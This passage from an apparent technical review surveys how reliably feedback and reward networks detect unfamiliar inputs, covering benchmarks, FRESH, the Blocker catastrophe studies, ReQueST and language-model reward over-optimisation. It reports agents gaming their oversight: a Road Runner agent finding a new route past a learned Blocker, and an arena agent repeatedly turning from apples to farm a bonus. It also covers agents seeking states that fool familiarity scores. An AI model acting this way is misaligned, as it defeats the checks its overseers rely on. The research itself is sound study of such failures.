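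Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the usual way of training a Gaussian process on features makes collapse more likely, because it includes a penalty that shrinks as the features of the training images line up. One such model classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.6% accuracy but separated them from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance. Their remedy is to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

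a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having huge effects. With this constraint, AUROC rose to 0.959, and a second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The type of network also changed in both comparisons, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) argues that the usual mathematical argument for this remedy does not apply to the networks people use in practice. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a suitable distance between inputs can be hard to choose in high dimensions. This is a serious problem for games. Moving the ball past the paddle in Breakout changes so few pixels that the lower limit allows the network to give the two states almost the same representation.

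### Density models can prefer foreign images

A density model estimates how probable an image is, without using labels. Rejecting low-density images can fail to catch unfamiliar ones, because the model can assign them a higher density than familiar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The result was 3.39 bits for the training images and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned a typical house number a probability about 2^3,300 times that of a new CIFAR-10 image.

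Two other types of density model made the same error. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of rating the photographs higher. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the smaller variance of the house-number images. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in models that synthesise speech.

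In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every number is 0. However, a random sample is almost always about √3,072, or 55, away from that point. Similarly, a plain grey image could have a very high density even though no photograph looks like it. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a difference between high density and typicality.

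The *typicality test* therefore rejects densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a single image it computes

|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over familiar images, and rejects the image if the result is large. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports good results with this test on house numbers. It still accepts any foreign image whose density happens to be ordinary.

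Better density models would not fix everything, because densities depend on how the data are written down, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a density of 1 everywhere. If we record its square instead, the density is 5 when the original number is 0.1 and 0.56 when it is 0.9. The squares contain the same information, but 0.1 now seems nine times as familiar as 0.9.

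The ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) avoids this problem because rewriting the data changes both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such a ratio is the principled score. But computing it requires a model of the unfamiliar inputs, which most projects lack.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The more the new inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the *best constant guess*, the output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the share of each category among the training labels for a classifier, and the average label for a network trained on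 squared error. The theorem about ReLU networks might suggest the opposite, that unfamiliar inputs generally produce extreme outputs.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the features of unfamiliar inputs shrinking from layer to layer. After training, each layer responds strongly to only a few directions. The features of familiar inputs mostly lie along these directions, but those of unfamiliar inputs match them less well. As the features shrink, the output comes to depend mostly on the constants that each layer adds. In the networks they tested, these constants alone produced an output close to the best constant guess. For a simplified type of deep ReLU network, they also proved that features outside one narrow direction per layer lead to very small outputs.

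A small example shows how this fits with the theorem. Suppose a network has learned that states near (1, 0) are good and states near (−1, 0) are bad, and that the gap between its raw scores is 5x₁. At (1, 0), its confidence is 0.993. The unfamiliar state (0.1, 0.995) is just as far from the origin but points in a direction that barely affects the gap, so the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is only 0.62. Multiplying this state by 20 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

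Hein and colleagues' theorem applies when an input is multiplied so that it grows without limit. Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs but kept their size within ordinary bounds, and their proof assumes inputs of length at most 1. Kang and colleagues' conditions are usually more realistic for a camera or a game screen.

But bounded inputs do not guarantee that predictions drift toward the best constant guess. When the researchers altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from that guess. The same happened when they added specks of noise to face photographs given to a network that estimated age. The network guessed higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs produced the usual drift.

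The best constant guess also isn't always cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer about a CIFAR-10 image, with 1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5, below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards these averages abstains. An ordinary classifier could not drift towards abstaining in this way, and almost never abstained.

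On unfamiliar inputs, a feedback network could easily drift towards a less helpful constant guess. The people in Xiao and colleagues' experiments gave about five negative labels for each positive one, so the best constant guess would be "bad" with a probability of 0.83, which would pass a confidence threshold of 0.8 and be treated as a real judgement. A reward model trained on squared error would drift towards the average reward, so an agent whose known options are all below average would have a reason to seek out unfamiliar states.

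### Current benchmark results

Most tests of familiarity scores use OpenOOD, a standard collection of image datasets, or follow its design. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains OpenOOD's two levels of difficulty. *Near* images show new categories that resemble the familiar ones, such as those in CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. *Far* images, such as handwritten digits or close-ups of textures, differ much more in content.

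*AOE* (2026) gives the results of plain softmax confidence on the two CIFAR datasets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which matches images with text, to check whether an image fits the names of familiar categories better than a list of other names. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on a large image classifier and reported the best one for each unfamiliar dataset. They also built a harder test from 655 mislabeled photographs in the ImageNet validation set that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One photograph labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish.

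| Source | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AOE*, softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 48% |
| *AOE*, softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 32% |
| *AOE*, softmax confidence | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 55% |
| *AOE*, softmax confidence | CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 59% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 61% |
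| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, best of 21 | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.967 | 17% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, best of 21 | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.941 | 21% |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, best of 21 | ImageNet | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 65% |

The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, a system can accept most unfamiliar images at this threshold. The best-of-21 figures are optimistic, since whoever builds a system has to choose its score before knowing what kind of unfamiliar image it will receive.

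Far images are often easier to detect, but in two of the table's comparisons they are harder. The ranking of methods also varies across tests. For CIFAR-100, *RankOOD* (2025) lists the Mahalanobis score with an AUROC of only 0.587 on near images and 0.694 on far ones, well below softmax confidence. But improved versions of the score were the best choice for six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on their new test.

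How well a network detects unfamiliar images depends on its training as well as on the score. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but different training. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy also make the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. No score was best for all the networks.

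The results can be far worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested scores on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every score that used no examples of unfamiliar inputs had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

Some benchmark results reflect mistakes in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a score with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than guessing (0.5). The test counted memos as unfamiliar, although the network's training data included memos. When Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 0.911. Mistakes can also make a method look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector tuned on one unfamiliar dataset may learn to recognise that dataset, and so do well on held-out images from the same source without being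 any better at recognising new things.

### Whether the methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that some errors will remain whatever formula is used to score familiarity. A classifier's outputs show which familiar category fits an input best, and its features show what helps to tell those categories apart. Neither was meant to show whether an input comes from outside those categories.

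Their experiments support much of this. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that each deserve a label, so networks are rightly uncertain about them. Output-based scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate the best result any score using those features could achieve. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult near dataset was below 0.95.

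They also object to ensembles because disagreement between the networks measures only what the labels leave undecided about the familiar categories. With unlimited familiar data, the networks would all give the same answers, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This objection is strong for ensembles of classifiers trained on millions of images. It is weaker for a feedback network trained on a few thousand human labels, which leave much undecided, but it would apply there too if people labelled huge numbers of states of one narrow kind.

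Adding an "anything else" category helps a network reject unfamiliar inputs only if the category's training examples resemble those inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar categories.

Some research suggests that classifiers contain more useful information than Li and colleagues' argument implies. If a network is confident that an image shows a dog but gives low scores to wolves and coyotes, the image may not be a dog. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) trained networks to preserve such patterns among the lower-ranked categories. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the share of unfamiliar images accepted, compared with ordinary training. They also proved,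 under a simple model of how images arise, that familiar and unfamiliar images should produce different patterns. An unfamiliar image can still produce the same whole pattern as a familiar one, so these results don't refute Li and colleagues, but they show that errors can be reduced substantially without examples of unfamiliar images.

Balachandran calls the two sets of findings complementary, because some apparent detection failures disappear once the test is fair. Even with corrected tests, Balachandran found that a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar inputs detected them much better than any score without such examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues saw a similar gap. One vision-language model accepted 51% of their unfamiliar images when a language model had guessed names for things outside the familiar categories, and 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names. The features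 contained nearly all the necessary information, but nobody would know the correct names in advance.

A feedback network shouldn't reject an input just because it comes from a different source than the training data. If a game changes the colour of its bricks, every screen is new, but people's judgements of the play still apply, and rejecting the screens would waste those judgements. The same problem arises in one of Li and colleagues' examples. They report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs in a second dataset. But that dataset uses the same three answers, so the model may well have been right to accept many of them.

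### When an agent chooses the inputs

These benchmarks average results over fixed collections of unfamiliar images, but an agent in training doesn't sample states from a fixed collection. Suppose a system correctly rejects 99% of unfamiliar states, and an agent can reach 500 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If the feedback network also overrates that state, training will make the agent return to it, and this can happen even when the AUROC is close to 1.

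A penalty for unfamiliar states can make the problem worse, because training rewards the agent for raising its familiarity score. The agent cannot edit individual pixels the way the researchers did with the handwritten digits, but over millions of steps it may still come across states that score as familiar for the wrong reasons. Kang and colleagues did not test multi-step decisions, which they list as future work.

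Image benchmarks also define "unfamiliar" by what is in the picture. A state that nobody has judged may contain only familiar things in a new arrangement, such as a ball just below the paddle. The first new states that a changing policy reaches may also be closer to the labelled ones than any near dataset in OpenOOD is to CIFAR-10.

When unfamiliar states are rare, even a good detector can reject far more familiar states than unfamiliar ones. If an agent visited 10,000 states, of which 10 were unfamiliar, a system with the best NINCO result in the table would reject about 8 of those 10, along with about 500 familiar states. A person who answered a question about each rejected state would spend more than 98% of that time on familiar states.

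## Experiments with agents trained on human labels

An agent can do well without a test for unfamiliar states. Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues' method for their bowling agent, has no measure of confidence and always uses its feedback network's output. On average, its agents outscored their own trainers after seven minutes of feedback and an expert player after 15 minutes. Agents that learned from the game's score still bowled badly after 50 to 100 million steps.

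Human feedback suits Bowling because the game delays its rewards. A player who knocks down all the pins gets the reward only at the end of the next turn, but a person can approve the throw as soon as the pins fall. Bowling is also an easy test of handling unfamiliar states, since every throw starts from much the same screen.

### FRESH and its ten heads

Xiao and colleagues included a rejection step in their method, FRESH, and tested it on Bowling and Skiing. A person watches slowed-down recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and states as good or bad. The person can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, but neither response goes into the training data.

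Xiao and colleagues assumed that each state has exactly one best action. For each action a, the feedback network gives a probability f(a) that it is the best one. The training loss is −log f(a) if the person marked the action good and −log(1 − f(a)) if the person marked it bad. In Bowling, which has four actions, a "good" label identifies the best action, while a "bad" label only rules out one of the four. Most of the labels people gave were "bad".

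The network has ten heads for actions and ten for states, all sharing the same early layers. Each head trains on its own random selection of the labels. The predicted best action is the one with the highest average probability across the ten action heads. The network predicts that a state is good if the state heads' average probability of "good" is above 0.5.

The confidence in a prediction is 1 − s, where s is the standard deviation of the heads' separate predictions:

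s = √( Σ (p_j − p̄)² / (K − 1) ).

Here p_j is the prediction of head j, p̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of heads. The system uses an output only if s is below a limit β. In the main experiments, β was 1.0 for actions and 0.02 for states.

Outputs that pass this test can add a bonus to the game's own reward:

total reward = game reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus.

The action bonus is 1 if the agent took the predicted best action and that prediction passed the test. The state bonus is 1 if the network predicted that the next state is good and that prediction passed the test. Otherwise, each bonus is 0.

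The agent therefore gets no state bonus for a state that the network either rejects as unfamiliar or confidently classifies as bad. This treats unfamiliar states cautiously, but the bonus gives the agent no more reason to avoid a known bad state than an unfamiliar one. Small bonuses can also lead an agent to stay where it is and keep collecting them, so Xiao and colleagues penalized the agent whenever the screen barely changed.

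### Why the action formula can hide disagreement

For states, s appears to measure the spread of ten probabilities, which is a reasonable measure of disagreement. (If the heads gave yes-or-no votes, a single dissenting head would make s about 0.32, so limits of 0.02 and 0.2 would keep the same outputs. In the experiments, they kept different shares.)

For actions, p_j is the number of the action that head j prefers. The numbers only label the actions, but the formula treats actions 2 and 3 as close together and actions 1 and 4 as far apart. If ten heads split evenly between actions 2 and 3, each differs from the average of 2.5 by 0.5, so s = √(10 × 0.25 / 9) = 0.53. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, each differs from the average by 1.5, so s = √(10 × 2.25 / 9) = 1.58.

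| Votes of the ten heads | Spread s | Result with β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for action 2, 5 for action 3 | 0.53 | used |
| 9 for action 1, 1 for action 4 | 0.95 | used |
| 8 for action 1, 2 for action 4 | 1.26 | rejected |
| 5 for action 1, 5 for action 4 | 1.58 | rejected |

The system can therefore use a prediction when the heads are evenly split and reject one when eight out of ten agree. Xiao and colleagues list the Bowling actions as no action, up, down and fire. If they numbered the actions in that order, the system would still use a prediction when the heads were evenly split between steering the ball up and down. If they numbered the Skiing actions in a similar way, a split between left and right would never lead to a rejection.

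Renumbering the actions would change which outputs the system rejects, even with the same heads and labels. The share of heads that disagree with the most popular action would be a better measure. That share is 50% in the table's first row and 20% in the third.

### What the game scores show

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, while the standard algorithm Double DQN scored 70.5. In Skiing, where scores are negative and higher is better, FRESH averaged −4,400, the same as the expert. It also did better there than an agent that simply took the feedback network's predicted best action, so the game's own reward helped FRESH improve on the human guidance.

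These results are impressive, but they don't show that rejection caused them. Deep TAMER reached about 180 in Bowling without rejecting anything. FRESH also used the game's score and different labels, and either could account for the seven-point difference.

Tests that changed one part of FRESH at a time are more informative. For these, Xiao and colleagues reused labels from the earlier Bowling runs. Labels on actions alone worked almost as well as labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone did not lead to high scores. They also compared four settings of the limits:

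| Limit for actions | Limit for states | Action outputs kept | State outputs kept | Bowling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100% | 100% | lower |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | about 97% | about 97% | lower |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | about 97% | about 85% | highest |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | about 85% | about 85% | lower |

The best setting also gave the steadiest scores. This is some evidence that moderate rejection helps, but it comes from four settings in one game. The labels on actions mattered most, and the best setting used nearly all the outputs trained on them.

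Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of heads. With one head, the agent scored below the human expert on average, and its results varied widely. Ten heads did better than five or 20. Rejection depends on disagreement between heads, so the one-head version had none. It also lost the benefit of averaging several predictions, and the test cannot separate these two effects.

All of these tests measured game scores, so they do not show whether the rejected states were unfamiliar or whether the network would have misjudged them. To find out, a person could label a random sample of rejected and accepted states, and the researchers could compare the network's error rates on the two. The researchers could also discard 15% of the state outputs at random. If the score rose by as much, the confidence formula would not explain the improvement.

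### Blocking catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues counted harmful errors directly. The catastrophes were entering the forbidden zone in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After a person oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to block actions on fairly weak evidence of danger, so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible.

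Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to different agents, including one rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The rule is simple, and a Blocker that has learned to track the paddle's height can still classify the new screens that a different agent may produce.

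In Pong, an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but was free to cause them, never completely stopped causing them. The researchers traced this to forgetting. As an agent continued to train, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Road Runner was harder. The player controls a bird that runs away from a coyote. Dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat part of it, and an unskilled agent can earn more points there than on the second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying to repeat the level, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no Blocker.

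Saunders and colleagues presume that the network erred because the position was unusual, which would be a clear case of false acceptance. But this explanation is less certain because they repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels they already had, then retraining it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Correcting old labels helped so much that novelty was probably not the whole problem. Some of the wrong labels may have been on frames similar to the corner, or wrong labels elsewhere may have weakened the general rule that the bird must not touch the coyote. Novelty could still have contributed, because cleaner labels can help a network apply the right rule to unfamiliar screens. Retraining also changes which inputs a network gets wrong, and an agent may need millions of frames to find the new errors.

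To separate these causes, one could retrain the Blocker twice, once with only the corrected labels and once with the old labels plus some new ones from the corner. This would help show whether rejecting unfamiliar inputs could have prevented the failure, since a familiarity score might have caught a strange screen position but not a familiar state with a wrong label. Even the repaired Blocker allowed about one death every 10,000 frames.

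How an agent explores also affects how useful the labels are. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared two agents in a small grid world where stepping into water was a catastrophe. One learned to predict the results of its actions and planned with these predictions, while the other learned by trial and error. A person oversaw each agent. After 1,000 steps of oversight, a blocker trained on the planning agent's steps was right on 89% of held-out examples and missed no dangerous actions, while one trained on the other agent's steps was right on 78% and missed 4% of the dangerous actions.

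With a blocker, the planning agent caused 22 catastrophes during all of training, and the ordinary agent caused 157. Some of this difference came from planning, since without a blocker the planning agent caused 100 catastrophes and the ordinary agent 188. The 22 catastrophes also show that a blocker can detect every danger on a held-out test and still not prevent every catastrophe during the rest of training.

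### When to collect labels, and which ones

In one Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, and the agent ended up playing endless rallies. Human error cannot explain this result, because a program that knew the true score supplied the labels. The labels were correct, but they covered the play of an agent that had barely begun to learn.

In their main Atari experiments, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour, then asked for more at a rate proportional to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. The rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it no longer used the first 2,500. This keeps the model fitted to current play, but could leave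 it less reliable if the agent returns to earlier behaviour.

Contractors also worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their labels in a narrow range of states. In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program labels.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models and used their disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call this method a crude approximation and suggest asking about the pairs whose answers they expect to help the agent most. Reward models may disagree strongly about a state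 that hardly affects what the agent should do. Disagreement affected only the choice of questions, and the agent received the average of the three scores in every state, however much they differed.

Later studies with fixed recordings of behaviour found better results for this kind of selection. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), questions chosen by ensemble disagreement were at least as good as random ones and often much better. In one test with a simulated running robot, they led to a score of 113.7, compared with 96.1 for random questions and 84.4 when disagreement was measured with dropout instead. In a small maze, an agent trained on 15 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) also reports an advantage over random selection, using labels from crowd workers who compared 100 pairs in several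 rounds.

The fixed recordings may explain part of the difference, because the ensemble can choose from all the behaviour that the policy will learn from, whereas Christiano and colleagues could ask only about states their agent had already reached. Neither approach can get a label for a dangerous state that is missing from the recordings and that the agent has not yet visited.

### Labels for imagined states

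*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that generates imaginary behaviour for a person to judge. It first trains a model of the environment to predict what happens after each action. It then searches for imaginary behaviour that would be useful to have labelled, the person labels the imagined states, and the reward model is retrained. An agent starts acting on the learned reward only after the person is satisfied with it.

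ReQueST asks four kinds of question. It looks for behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, and behaviour far from anything already labelled. For each kind, it maximises

usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the behaviour),

where the environment model supplies the probability. A large λ keeps the imagined behaviour realistic, while a small one allows stranger questions.

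Queries about behaviour with a high predicted reward are meant to find loopholes before an agent can exploit them. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations contained neutral states near the lower left corner and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model wrongly extended this pattern past the goal and gave the upper right corner the highest score. ReQueST therefore queried that corner early on, and the label "neutral" corrected the mistake.

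Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in the opposite corner, near the trap. Two comparison methods had collected labels only on states the agent visited from its original starting point, so they had never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent never entered an unsafe state, and its reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data.

This advantage depended on distribution shift. When the agent was tested from its original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Labelling imagined states can therefore help if conditions change, but it uses some of the available labels on states the agent may never meet.

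ReQueST also needs an environment model that can produce the unfamiliar states. The researchers made this easy in two of their three tests. On the map, the method could query any position. In a test with handwritten digits, the labelled examples were the digits 5 to 9 and the new ones were 0 to 4, but the image generator had been trained on all ten digits. A robot's environment model might never produce a staircase if its training data contained none.

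In all three tests, the labels came from a program that had access to the true reward and could label any image, however strange. A person asked to label the strangest images might not understand them. In a car racing game, unrestricted searches produced incomprehensible images, and the method worked best when it kept the imagined behaviour as realistic as possible.

### Imagined states with human labellers

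*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the program with human contractors. The agent saw a simulated three-dimensional arena from its own viewpoint and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. In two further jobs, of eight hours and two hours, contractors labeled 700 imagined clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment.

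The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that used ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. Removing those mistakes from the data made little difference to how safely the finished agent behaved. The agent could learn to stay away from the edge without any example of a fall because contractors gave low scores to positions near it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

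Performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, so the amount of labelling was not the main limit. The poor quality of the imagined video was a larger problem. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. The predicted reward then fluctuated too, and in rare cases the reward model did not respond to an apple in plain view.

Contractors were told to draw a score of 0 when a clip was too blurry to judge, and they also drew 0 when no apple was in sight. The reward model therefore learned the same score for both cases, much as FRESH gives no bonus for either bad states or rejected ones. A separate "can't tell" label would have kept the two cases apart and could have helped to train a rejection step.

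The reward model's error on held-out labels predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the imagined clips did not represent the states the finished agent would visit. Rahtz and colleagues eventually chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application.

Their agent also found a loophole in a reward they had written by hand. To encourage it to eat apples rather than just stand next to them, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This was supposed to happen when the agent ate an apple and it disappeared. But the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, and turned back to do it again.

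### Rewards and corrections for robots

Some projects reduce human labelling further by taking the reward from a pretrained vision-language model. A person describes the task in a sentence, and the reward measures how well the robot's camera image matches that sentence. In 2023, Juan Rocamonde and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel. Pretraining on many kinds of images may make more of a robot's states familiar to the model, but the model still scores every image, including unfamiliar ones. It also has no information about a particular owner's wishes beyond what the sentence contains.

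An owner with more specific wishes can correct the robot directly. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, used corrections such as "more to the left", which they call relative feedback. A feedback network φ learns to predict the correction for a given state s and action a. The system then applies it repeatedly:

new action = a + φ(s, a).

It stops when the corrections become very small or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

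This kind of label is more informative than scalar feedback, a simple "good" or "bad". To speed up learning by the same amount, scalar feedback needed about five times as many labels in a simulated billiards game, and almost ten times as many in a task where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal. A program supplied the labels in these comparisons. For a test with a real robot, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing from "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". After training in simulation, the robot crossed several real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

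Relative feedback also helped a trained robot cope with a small distribution shift. Rotating the readings of its distance sensor by 15 degrees lowered its success rate in simulation from 93% to 72%. Corrections learned from 500 labels raised it to 82%.

Repeated corrections are risky because each one moves the action further from those that people have labelled. For this kind of adaptation, Schiavi and colleagues trained the network to make corrections of about 2 degrees, so turning the robot by 60 degrees takes about 30 corrections in the same direction. An early error can lead to larger ones. They collected labels on the corrected actions as well, and limited how far the final action could be from the original.

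They then moved the simulated robot to a very different building, with thin obstacles, doorways and narrow corridors. For comparison, they replaced the feedback network with a route planner that had the information needed to find good paths.

| Source of corrections | Largest allowed change | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 68% | 4% |
| feedback network | 60 degrees | 65% | 8% |
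| feedback network | 180 degrees | 61% | 21% |
| route planner | 60 degrees | 73% | 3% |
| route planner | 180 degrees | 93% | 3% |

The route planner's results show that large corrections could have helped greatly, but the feedback network had not learned the right ones. With a limit of 180 degrees, the network's corrections made collisions about five times as common. The 60-degree limit prevented much of this harm but also ruled out most of the possible improvement, because it applied equally to every state. A reliable familiarity score could allow large corrections where the labels support them and leave the robot's action unchanged elsewhere.

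## Experiments with reward models for language

When researchers train language models on human feedback, their usual precaution is also a limit that applies equally in every state. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, and the limit is a KL penalty that keeps the policy generating the reply from moving far from its starting point, whether or not the labels support a change.

### What a preference pair teaches

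Most labels for language models are preference pairs, in which a person marks the better of two replies to the same prompt. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply is just "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions can change.

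Researchers usually make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the previous layer's features. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 of these features. Training then raises the predicted probability of the choices people made, using the same formula Christiano and colleagues used for clips of games.

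The person chose the reply about Ramaphosa, which was correct, longer and more cautious than the other. Giving more weight to any of these qualities raises the predicted probability of that choice, and the pair doesn't show which of them the person cared about. Other pairs help to separate these qualities, but 2,000 pairs are too few to determine 4,096 weights. Two reward models could fit all the labels and still disagree about a long, cautious reply that names the wrong president.

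Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Even a large λ does not ensure that the policy's replies resemble the labelled ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the labelled replies generally do not come from the starting policy. Even an unchanged policy can therefore write replies unlike any that people have judged.

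### Scores that rise while quality falls

Asking people to judge enough replies to track quality throughout many training runs would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the reply with the higher score, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

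They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n replies and the system keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10.0 for 60,000.

With both methods, the small model's score kept rising while the judge's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the judge's score was close to

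d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors in the small model reduce it. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gain, 0.8, at d = 2, which takes about 150 replies per prompt. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

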